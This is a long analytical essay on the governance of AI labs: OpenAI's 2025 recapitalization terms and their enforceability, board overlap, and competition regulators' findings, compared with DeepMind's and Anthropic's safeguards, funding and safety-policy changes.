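Some critics wanted the attorneys general to go further. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI told him in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen urged both officials to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the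 business. It argued that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023.

Bonta's office signed an agreement with OpenAI on October 27, 2025, that sets out the Foundation's powers in detail (California Attorney General, 2025). Jennings announced the next day that she would not object.

The Foundation's special Class N shares give its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, to sell itself, or to let other shareholders vote on directors. The Foundation keeps these powers only while it holds the shares, and only the Foundation can decide to give them up.

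On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". This rule is much stricter than what the law requires of an ordinary public benefit corporation (PBC).

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk tests. The company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot join the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive everything its directors receive.

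The rule that only the mission counts has a weakness, because directors could still find grounds to refuse more safety testing. At Lantern, an invented lab, the safety team asked for six more weeks of testing when $500 million depended on a June launch. Under OpenAI's rule, the directors could not weigh the $500 million against the tests. But they could argue, with support from OpenAI's charter, that a delay would harm humanity by letting a less careful rival get ahead. They could also call the launch date a commercial matter, in which case the rule would not apply. The committee could disagree and stop the release, so the outcome depends heavily on how independent its members are.

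The agreement with California also requires OpenAI to publish the 2018 charter as a description of the principles it will use. The merge-and-assist clause therefore remains among the company's published principles, although Altman left it out of his own in 2026. The clause would be hard to enforce because California doesn't explicitly require OpenAI to keep every promise in the charter, and Delaware's announcement refers only to "using the principles" in it.

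The attorneys general also had to consider whether the nonprofit was getting a fair price. Jennings hired her own financial adviser, Moelis & Company. Bonta's agreement relies on OpenAI's statement that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Neither official ruled on the 2019 transfer of assets to the capped-profit company, a transfer that Karnofsky had thought undervalued the nonprofit.

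### Who can enforce the conditions

Most of the conditions depend on the Foundation's directors or on the attorneys general. Disputes under California's agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the only parties to the agreement are the attorney general and OpenAI. An employee who saw the company ignore the safety committee could tell the attorney general's office but almost certainly couldn't sue under the agreement.

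| Condition | Who can act on it |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors. | The Foundation's board, by using its shares. California's attorney general can go to court if OpenAI takes the power away. |
| The company's directors consider only the mission on safety questions. | The Foundation, by replacing directors who break the rule. The attorney general can go to court. The rule is in the company's own charter of incorporation, so shareholders might be able to sue too. |
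| The safety committee can halt a release. | The committee. The Foundation can enforce its contract with the company, and the attorney general can go to court. |
| OpenAI gives 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission. | The attorney general. |
| The company reports publicly on its progress toward the mission every year. | The attorney general. |

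The 21-day notice gives the attorney general time to study a deal, with experts at OpenAI's expense, and to ask a court to stop it if it looks unlawful, but not the power to veto it. Delaware will also get advance notice of significant changes in governance.

Regular meetings should make it easier to spot problems early. Senior people from the company must be available to the California attorney general's office every quarter, and the Foundation's directors on its mission committee twice a year. But the state also has an economic interest in OpenAI, and an attorney general who sued the company would be suing one of California's most valuable employers. The agreement opens by describing OpenAI's contribution to the state, including thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year for the economy, and in its first term OpenAI agrees to keep its headquarters there.

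The attorney general has more time to sue than Musk had, because California law generally gives the office ten years to bring claims over charitable assets. Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalization but reserved all his other rights, so he or a successor could probably still challenge what OpenAI did with the nonprofit's property in 2019. Bonta declined to join Musk's lawsuit in 2025 and has shown no sign of planning his own.

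### The same people on both boards

Robert Weissman, one of Public Citizen's leaders, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control "is illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His claim is slightly too strong, because the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. But the board had to take him back within days, so this one clear exception mostly supports Weissman's point.

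The critics' best evidence is that seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board after the recapitalization. If the company's directors approved a risky launch and the Foundation needed to consider replacing them, those seven would be judging themselves.

Both attorneys general tried to reduce this overlap. They gave the Foundation until late October 2026, a year after the recapitalization, to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who did not sit on the company's board. This is a modest requirement, because if the Foundation's board kept eight members, six could still serve on both boards and outvote the other two. California also requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties, which the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers will provide.

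Overlap between the two boards has some advantages. Two of the nonprofit's directors in 2022 didn't know ChatGPT was coming out, and people who sit on both boards should be much better informed. Investors also chose none of the company's directors. But informed directors are useful to the mission only if they are willing to act against the company, and the overlap makes that less likely. A public record of the safety committee delaying a model the company wanted to release would be the best answer to Weissman.

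### What competition authorities found

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began to examine Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, soon after Microsoft helped Sam Altman return to OpenAI. It wanted to know whether Microsoft had gained more control over the company. Under British merger law, the CMA can investigate when one company has "material influence" over another, meaning it can sway the other's policy, or "de facto control", meaning it decides that policy in practice.

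In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019 but had not gained control of it. The CMA therefore had no power to review the partnership as a merger and closed the case. It warned that this decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

Microsoft's witnesses emphasized at trial that the company had no votes on OpenAI's board. But the CMA, which had no stake in Musk's dispute, concluded that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI since its first investment in 2019. The CMA stopped well short of Musk's claim that OpenAI was captured.

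In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using the agency's power to demand documents from companies. They found that the cloud companies had received large equity or revenue-sharing rights, and in some cases rights to be consulted or to exercise some control. The AI labs had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff worried that these terms could make it harder for a lab to change suppliers, leave other developers short of computing power and talent, and give the investors sensitive information about the labs' technology and business. They did not conclude that any company had broken the law.

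These terms also worry people who care about the mission, but the regulators were asking whether the partnerships would harm rivals and customers. A lab can be dangerously careless in a very competitive market, and more competition may make it more careless, as OpenAI's charter warned. Competition law could also get in the way of safety. If OpenAI tried to merge with another leading lab to end a race between them, the CMA and the Federal Trade Commission could examine the merger, and they might try to block it because it would remove one of the few companies at the frontier.

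## Have other labs kept more of their mission under similar deals?

DeepMind and Anthropic also took money from large technology companies on terms meant to protect their missions. DeepMind sold itself outright and lost almost every protection it had bargained for. Anthropic sold minority stakes to several competing companies and has kept more of its independence. But its safeguards depend heavily on its seven founders, and it has dropped the strictest promise in its safety policy.

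| | DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share owned by big technology companies | All of it, by Google since 2014 | 28 percent by Amazon and Google in November 2026, plus smaller stakes held by others |
| What say they have | Google can overrule the lab on anything. | Amazon's and Google's shares normally carry no vote, but suppliers and funders have rights under their contracts. |
| Main protection for the mission | An ethics board and a reported ban on military use | A trust that elects four of the seven directors |
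| Who can enforce it | Apparently nobody outside Google | The trustees, the company, the founders' voting company, and a few very large shareholders |

### What DeepMind's conditions were worth

Google paid a reported £400 million for DeepMind in January 2014. The lab had little revenue, but Facebook had also wanted to buy it, so the founders could ask for conditions as well as money. Google reportedly agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and to set up an ethics board to oversee it. Neither company has published the terms.

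The ethics board seems to have met only once. In *Supremacy*, her 2024 book about DeepMind and OpenAI, Olson reports that it met at SpaceX in 2015, with Musk present. A few months later, Musk helped found OpenAI, a competitor to DeepMind. In 2019 The Economist's magazine *1843* reported that DeepMind's founders had also signed an agreement with Google that would put any AGI they built under the ethics board's control. This resembled OpenAI's AGI clause, but it offered very little protection without a working board.

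DeepMind's leaders then tried to get some of their independence back. According to a 2021 report in The Wall Street Journal, they spent years asking for a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought a single company should not control powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021. The founders had little to bargain with by then, because Google owned all the shares and covered the lab's losses, and its parent company had recently written off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt.

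In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain. The combined lab's main job became building Gemini, Google's competitor to ChatGPT. Two years later the Financial Times reported that the lab was holding back some research papers so that competitors could not use them.

The ban on military use weakened more slowly. In 2018, after employees protested a Pentagon contract, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at DeepMind, about 5 percent of its staff, signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, TIME reported. They worried that Google was selling DeepMind's models to armed forces through its cloud business. Google didn't end the contracts, and in February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons from its AI principles. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change, which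 argued that democracies should lead in AI. That December the Pentagon began offering Gemini to its whole workforce.

Nothing suggests that Google broke a contract, because an owner can change its own subsidiary's rules. Enforcing the 2014 conditions would have required someone outside Google with both the right and a reason to do so.

Google's money also paid for work that served DeepMind's mission very well. DeepMind's AlphaFold system predicted the structures of some 200 million proteins, and Google lets anyone use the predictions for free. The work won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Hassabis also gained influence over all of Google's AI that he could not have had at a small London company. People who think a careful person inside the richest lab is worth more than an independent lab without enough computing power can call the sale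 a success. But it is hard to say what his influence prevented, and he ended up defending the company's reversal on military use.

### Who paid for Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely because they had stopped trusting its leaders, but they accepted the same premise about money. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the lawyers who designed Anthropic's governance, wrote in a Harvard Law School forum post, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that the company believed it could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. That is very close to the argument in OpenAI's charter for staying at the frontier, and acting on it is just as expensive.

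Anthropic became a public company in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) put the total raised at about $119.5 billion, including some $2 billion that went to existing shareholders. About $26 billion came from a private sale to seven companies, among them Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon did not take part but had already invested $18 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that Amazon owned 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent after the listing.

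Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a fund for public benefit. At the offer price of $83 a share, the whole company would be worth around $1.4 trillion and Amazon's stake around $200 billion. Amazon has therefore made roughly eleven times its money, about the same multiple as Microsoft had made on OpenAI by October 2025. Anthropic's shares have no profit cap like the one OpenAI used to have. The public's claim is the fund, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, and the founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their shares.

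Amazon and Google have much less formal power at Anthropic than Microsoft had at OpenAI. Anthropic explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator in October, that its "strategic business partners" mainly hold Class N shares. These have the same financial rights as ordinary shares but no vote except where the law requires one. By contrast, Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI gave it the power to block a merger.

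Anthropic's other investors used to have more say. From 2023, investors in its later funding rounds elected one director. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that under earlier versions of the company's charter, certain decisions needed the approval of either that director or 61 percent of the board. This power was weaker than Microsoft's veto, since 61 percent of the board could approve a decision without that director. The list of decisions was in an agreement that Anthropic had not published, so outsiders had trouble finding out what investors could block, as they did with Microsoft.

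The suppliers' contracts now matter more than their votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Before the listing, $20 billion was still conditionally available to Anthropic. Google's purchase of about $10 billion in shares counted toward that sum, leaving about $10 billion. The best evidence of a revenue target at OpenAI in 2022 was what Altman told his staff, whereas Anthropic has such a condition in writing and for more money.

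Broadcom, a chip company, supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it money for the rent, and now owns about $1 billion of its stock. The loans could reach $42 billion at 9 percent interest, which Anthropic would add to the debt instead of paying in cash. If it borrowed the full amount, it would owe almost $3.8 billion in interest after a year. The debt would keep growing if Anthropic delayed a product, whereas a shareholder without a vote could only complain about the delay.

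Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, six times what Amazon had invested. Amazon and other cloud companies also help sell Anthropic's models. Their online marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023.

Zinner reports that Anthropic has committed roughly $900 billion to all its suppliers over many years, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so without growth, sales would not cover the $70.7 billion. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion in cash before the listing, which added about $117 billion after fees. Anthropic could therefore survive a long pause in 2027, but several years of slow growth would be much harder to survive.

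### How the trust chooses directors

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company thought being a public benefit corporation was not enough. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so directors who are free to consider the public still answer to investors. Anthropic therefore created a stockholder with no financial interest in the company, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and let it elect a growing share of the board.

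The trust won the right to elect a majority in February 2026. The process now works as follows.

1. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. There are five positions. Terms last one year, and trustees can renew them without limit.
2. The trustees use the trust's single Class T share to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, whom they can also remove. One of the four seats requires an additional approval, so the trustees can't fill a majority of the board entirely by themselves.
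3. A company owned by the seven founders uses a single Class F share to elect the other three directors. That share carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, so it outweighs every other shareholder. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of these seats.
4. The board oversees Dario Amodei and his managers, who run the company. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy.

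If Amodei wants to release a model that the trustees consider dangerous, they can't forbid it. They can try to persuade the four directors they elected, who could outvote the other three, and replace any who refuse. But if even one of the four sides with the founders, the release goes ahead until the trustees replace that director.

The trust lost its board majority in May 2026, when one of its four directors resigned. By early October the trustees had not replaced him. That left three trust directors and three others, with the chief executive, Amodei, breaking ties unless he had a conflict of interest. For more than four months, he could have won a vote against all of the trust's directors. The trustees could have restored the majority by filling the seat, and their delay does not suggest that they expected a fight.

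Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its first five trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees in October 2026 as a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. They are independent and experienced, but none is known for work on the main risk Anthropic's mission addresses.

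Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He thought the founders' role in picking them might help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

### Who can overrule the trust

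Anthropic's lawyers wrote the 2023 rules so that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues called this a "failsafe" that protects stockholders. The required majority would grow as the trust gained power.

Anthropic said that the trust was an experiment and that people rarely get something like this right on the first try. This argument is stronger than critics sometimes allow, because without a failsafe, five people whom no one outside the company elected could misuse control of one of the world's most powerful companies, and no one could stop them.

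But Anthropic's 2023 explanation left out the size of the majority, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a few big investors could defeat the trust together. A few weeks before the filing, loops was still urging the company to publish the trust agreement. A Wall Street Journal report, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), also described the trust as opaque. A lab should publish the terms of any safeguard it asks the public to rely on, but Anthropic published the agreement only when it wanted to sell shares.

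The override has since become less useful to investors and more useful to insiders. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree. Employees other than the founders hold separate Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters. Amazon and Google have no general vote and do not seem to have a comparable power.

This protects the trust from the suppliers but leaves it exposed to the people who work at Anthropic. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to defeat their board in 2023. If Anthropic's trustees elected directors who halted a profitable launch for a year, employees who disagreed could vote with the founders to change the trust. Anthropic's staff may care more about safety than OpenAI's did, as Jacob Coxon found when he worked at both labs, but they also have a great deal of money in the company.

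The founders' voting share has few limits. It lapses if the voting company has fewer than three founders for 90 days, and it follows the votes of ordinary shareholders if most of the founders cannot agree. Each founder could give away 98 percent of their stock and keep the same voting power. Musk had wanted majority control of OpenAI for himself. Anthropic's arrangement divides control among seven people and lets the trust choose most of the board, but it still depends on the founders remaining trustworthy.

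Outsiders can do little if the trustees neglect their duty. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that outside shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10 percent of certain voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. The trustees, the company and the founders' voting company can also enforce it, but members of the public can't.

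OpenAI's mission has stronger legal protection than Anthropic's in one respect, because California's attorney general can go to court over it. OpenAI's safety committee can also stop a release, while Frazier said he had seen no explicit rule requiring Anthropic's managers to defer to the board on such a decision. However, Anthropic's trustees must have no financial stake in the company, and OpenAI's two boards had mostly the same members.

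### What Anthropic did when the mission was expensive

In 2024 Anthropic reportedly ruled out money from Saudi Arabia. In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to follow in business. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, followed in February 2026.

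Amodei reasoned that the Gulf had perhaps $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without some of it. He warned that investors could gain soft power if Anthropic hoped they would fund the next round, and he said the company should refuse if they asked for anything more than a financial stake. The memo is unusually honest about a funding decision, although Amodei wrote it for staff and not for the public. But he still favored seeking the money despite the risk he described, and OpenAI could have made the same argument about Microsoft in 2019.

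Anthropic was firmer with the US Department of Defense. It never had a general ban on military work like the one DeepMind reportedly secured, and in July 2025 it signed a contract with the department worth up to $200 million. But it forbade the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded in February 2026 that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, Amodei refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with defense contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

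Anthropic sued, saying the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked them in March while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation. Reuters reported that some investors had pressed Anthropic to calm the dispute, but the company did not give up the two restrictions.

This refusal is the best evidence that Anthropic's funders do not control it. Amodei gave up government business and risked much more over a principle while he was raising huge sums. The refusal may have had some commercial benefit, because it probably helped Anthropic with customers and recruits who admired it, but the company could not have known that the benefit would outweigh the loss. Google's 2014 promise to DeepMind was reportedly much broader than Anthropic's restrictions and didn't survive, whereas the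 people who had set Anthropic's restrictions could still say no.

In the same week, Anthropic weakened its safety policy. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. The version released in February 2026 dropped that unilateral promise. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while competitors went ahead. Anthropic said it would publish regular risk reports and separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

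Kaplan's argument may be correct, and a promise that a company no longer believes in is also dangerous. But competitors were already racing in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and won trust for it. The commitment was easy to make when Anthropic's models were far from the danger level, and Anthropic dropped it as they came closer. Something similar happened to OpenAI's merge-and-assist clause, but at Anthropic no investor needed a veto, because managers decided on their own that keeping up was more important.

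The current policy gives the trust one real power. Amodei and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. But if they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little risk because other companies are building dangerous AI anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report, Sharma writes. This limits the use of the excuse that a lab in a race is most likely to make. But it is less secure than a rule in the company's charter, because Anthropic has already rewritten the policy.

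Anthropic points to other sacrifices in its filing. According to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan, it limited access to Mythos Preview, a model especially good at hacking, and chose not to build image and video generators to save computing power for research and safety. Restricting Mythos meant turning away customers who wanted it. The decision about image and video generators is weaker evidence, since a company that sells mostly to businesses might have skipped them anyway. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and he concluded from it that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

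A month later Anthropic did slow down slightly. On November 30 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about a twentieth of its length. An effect this small is plausible if research continues during the delay and rivals do not stop. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress that could be badly wrong, and it does not measure whether Anthropic used the time to make its own systems safer. Still, it suggests that a single lab can give up something valuable without slowing the race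 much.

The delay is also a fairly easy test of the funding. Anthropic announced it ten days after closing its share sale, when it had more cash than ever. Supplier payments due in the coming year average about $1.4 billion a week, or around $8 billion over six weeks, and most of that would pay for computers still in use for other work. A company with nearly $250 billion can absorb this. Sharma suggests that boards plan for a 90-day delay before they approve a launch and work out how it would affect cash, customers and executives' pay. Anthropic could probably pass that test today, but it would be harder with larger loans and stalled sales.

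### One dominant investor or several

Anthropic's mix of investors seems to have protected it from some of OpenAI's problems. Amazon and Google are competitors, and neither would want the other to own Anthropic's best technology exclusively. In November 2024, the British competition authority decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, unlike Microsoft at OpenAI. That finding may be out of date because Google has invested much more since then, but it is the closest thing to a neutral comparison of the two kinds of deal.

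A lab with several suppliers is also harder to threaten than OpenAI was when it depended on Microsoft's servers. Anthropic trains models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so it could keep working if one of them stopped supplying it. It would still be in serious trouble, because spare computing power on that scale is scarce and Anthropic has already sold services that depend on it.

Having more investors does little to protect a lab from pressures they all share. Amazon earns more when Anthropic buys more cloud services, Broadcom earns more when Anthropic rents more equipment, and Google is more likely to release its remaining money if Anthropic's revenue grows. They can push in the same direction without coordinating. A group of investors can protect a lab from a demand that would help one at the others' expense, such as an exclusive license, but it offers much less protection from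 pressure to release products quickly. That pressure is closer to what OpenAI's safety staff complained about after 2022.

Google's position is more complicated, because it owns DeepMind and about an eighth of Anthropic. If Anthropic paused, Google's stake might lose value while Gemini gained customers. Google might therefore accept a pause at Anthropic more easily than Microsoft would have accepted one at OpenAI in 2022, when Microsoft had no comparable model of its own. But Google would accept it because Google could get ahead, and that would not make AI development any safer.

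OpenAI and Anthropic differ in too many other ways for their records to show which arrangement works better. Anthropic's founders had watched OpenAI's deal go wrong and could structure their own deals to avoid the same problems. They also raised most of their money after ChatGPT, when large companies were competing to invest, while OpenAI in 2019 had found one company willing to invest a billion dollars. A lab that investors are competing to fund can insist on having several of them and on giving them no votes. Anthropic's better safeguards may therefore come from its bargaining power, and the number of investors may matter little.

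Both labs also survived, which makes them unusual. Inflection AI, a public benefit corporation, had Microsoft, Nvidia, Bill Gates and Reid Hoffman among its backers. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Inflection's chief executive was Mustafa Suleyman, who had helped negotiate DeepMind's ethics board ten years earlier. His second lab lost its independence because it could not afford to compete, despite having several investors and a public-benefit charter. Other labs may have refused all corporate money and stayed too small for anyone to study.

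The contrast is weakening because OpenAI now has many large investors too, and Microsoft owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. A harder test would come if Anthropic, while short of cash, wanted to delay a model it needed to meet Google's revenue targets. It has not yet had to make that choice in public.

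## By what criteria do observers judge such deals?

People began to judge Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in July 2019, before outsiders knew its terms. Ben Recht, a Berkeley professor who thought OpenAI had never had a real mission, called the lab "this weird Silicon Valley vanity project" and pointed out that Microsoft already had a respected research institute of its own, Kahn reported. Brockman answered critics by saying that licensing some technology would pay for OpenAI's work on AGI. Neither really answered the other, because Recht was judging the founders' motives and Brockman was judging the use of the money. Critics and defenders have since used at least nine criteria, and some of their disagreement comes from applying different ones.

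### Whether the lab needed the money

Defenders usually argue first that the deals are necessary. In its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, a model only two years older. It also defended the restructuring it was then planning as a way to raise money, saying many potential investors had turned it down because it could not offer them ordinary shares.

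The best-known reply is *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter that asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop that restructuring. Its signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, several law professors, and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. They argued that competitive advantage was not a sufficient reason for it. OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and building AGI is only one way to pursue that. They quoted Brockman's 2019 statement that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Money that keeps OpenAI ahead therefore serves the mission only if humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead than with a rival in the lead.

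The signatories doubted that it was. They cited hurried safety tests, the broken promise of computing power for safety research, and reports that OpenAI had privately lobbied against regulation it supported in public. They wrote that OpenAI's duty to put humanity first set it apart from its competitors, and that it was proposing to give up that duty in order to compete. This argument is strong against OpenAI's early 2025 plan but weaker against the 2019 deal, because the nonprofit stayed in charge of the company that took Microsoft's money.

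An outsider can check a lab's claim that it needed a deal by looking at what other money the lab sought, what it turned down, and what it had promised to do. But a lab in a race can always show that it needs more money. Brian Merchant, who studied OpenAI's business for the AI Now Institute, recalls Altman telling an audience in spring 2019 that OpenAI had never made any revenue and had no plans to. It had made investors "a soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. A lab with that plan needs investors until it builds AGI, so its need for money is partly a result of its own plan.

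Merchant also thinks OpenAI was probably never the altruistic venture it claimed to be. If so, there was no mission for the money to serve, and it hardly matters whether the money was necessary. But some of his evidence is thin. He quotes an email in which Musk saw value in "having the public root for us to succeed", which a sincere charity would also want.

### How likely the lab must be to keep its mission

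Even a lab that needs the money has to ask whether the added influence is worth the risk to its mission. Suppose Lantern, an invented lab with made-up numbers, is deciding whether to accept an investment. Without the money, it has 2 percent of the influence over how AI develops and a 95 percent chance of keeping its mission. With the money, those figures become 20 percent and *q*. While Lantern is faithful to its mission, it does good in proportion to its influence, so with the money it scores 0.20.

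First, assume that a lab that loses its mission does no harm and simply stops doing good.

- Refusing the money is worth 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019.
- Accepting it is worth 0.20 × *q*.
- Accepting is better if 0.20 × *q* is more than 0.019, so *q* must exceed 0.019 ÷ 0.20 = 0.095, or 9.5 percent.

Now assume that a lab that loses its mission does as much harm as a faithful lab does good.

- Refusing the money is worth 0.02 × 0.95 − 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.018.
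- Accepting it is worth 0.20 × *q* − 0.20 × (1 − *q*), which equals 0.20 × (2*q* − 1).
- Accepting is better if 2*q* − 1 is more than 0.018 ÷ 0.20 = 0.09, so *q* must exceed 0.545, or 54.5 percent.

If an unfaithful lab did three times as much harm as a faithful one does good, *q* would have to exceed 77 percent.

Two people could agree that Lantern has a 40 percent chance of keeping its mission and still disagree about the deal, because they differ on how much harm Lantern would do if it abandoned that mission. The dispute about OpenAI is largely of this kind. Someone who thinks that Google would otherwise have had the influence, and that a purely commercial OpenAI would be no worse than Google, should expect almost no harm from OpenAI abandoning its mission. The estimate should be much higher for someone who thinks a commercial OpenAI is one more competitor making everybody hurry.

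The arithmetic leaves out a lot, including that a lab can lose only part of its mission, probably slowly, and that a small lab can have influence that doesn't depend on money, for example by publishing a safety method that other labs copy. Still, a lab deciding whether to sign needs some estimate of *q*, and most of the other criteria are ways of making one.

### Who can block or remove whom

Musk made the best-known accusation about control in 2020, when he tweeted that Microsoft had captured OpenAI and that its exclusive license to GPT-3 seemed "like the opposite of open" (CNN, 2020). After the crisis of November 2023, Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, described OpenAI as under Microsoft's "de-facto control" and wrote that Nadella had forced the board's hand by guaranteeing jobs to anyone who left. OpenAI told California's attorney general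 that Microsoft had never controlled it, either in corporate governance or under antitrust law. It said that Microsoft had no seats on the nonprofit's board and that the two companies had negotiated at arm's length.

An outsider can test these claims by listing who appoints and removes the directors and who must approve each major decision. OpenAI is right that Microsoft could not appoint a majority of its board, but Microsoft could veto a merger. The British competition authority found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control, which fits the evidence better than either side's description.

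The main weakness of this criterion is that legal powers can be useless in a crisis. The nonprofit's board had the legal power to fire Altman, but he was back within a week. The power to remove directors also means little if the people who hold it would have to remove themselves. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published in October 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

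### Whether the lab can get out

*Not for Private Gain* argues that no price could compensate OpenAI's nonprofit for losing control of the company. The billions from a sale could not buy back the same influence over AGI. The paper compares this to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. The comparison works if OpenAI is likely to be the lab that builds AGI. If another lab builds it first, control of OpenAI would be worth much less, and the nonprofit might regret not taking the money.

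An outsider judging whether a lab can undo a deal needs to know when the terms expire, who may end them early, and what the lab would owe if it left. OpenAI could not cancel its deal with Microsoft alone, but the two companies rewrote it in 2025 and again in 2026. Microsoft lost its exclusive rights, but OpenAI's investors also stopped being subject to a profit cap meant to protect the public. The ability to renegotiate therefore helps the mission only if the lab's promises to the public are harder to cancel than its promises to the funder.

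### Dependence on one supplier

One criterion is how much a lab depends on its corporate funder. According to Hetzner, Nadella said in November 2023, "There is no OpenAI without Microsoft leaning in in a deep way." The AI Now Institute applies the same criterion in its warning about the whole field.

The best measure would be how long the lab could survive a dispute with its corporate backer. Suppose a lab called Lantern needs 18 months to move its training to another cloud company but has only enough cash for six. Its current supplier could then get its way without a vote on the board. Outsiders can rarely find both numbers, though a publicly traded lab has to disclose its cash and its largest commitments.

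Defenders can reply that Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. It was building products on OpenAI's models and had few alternatives of its own, so it could not easily have switched off the servers. But because Microsoft was so rich, it could probably have held out longer than OpenAI in a dispute that hurt both.

### Limits on profit

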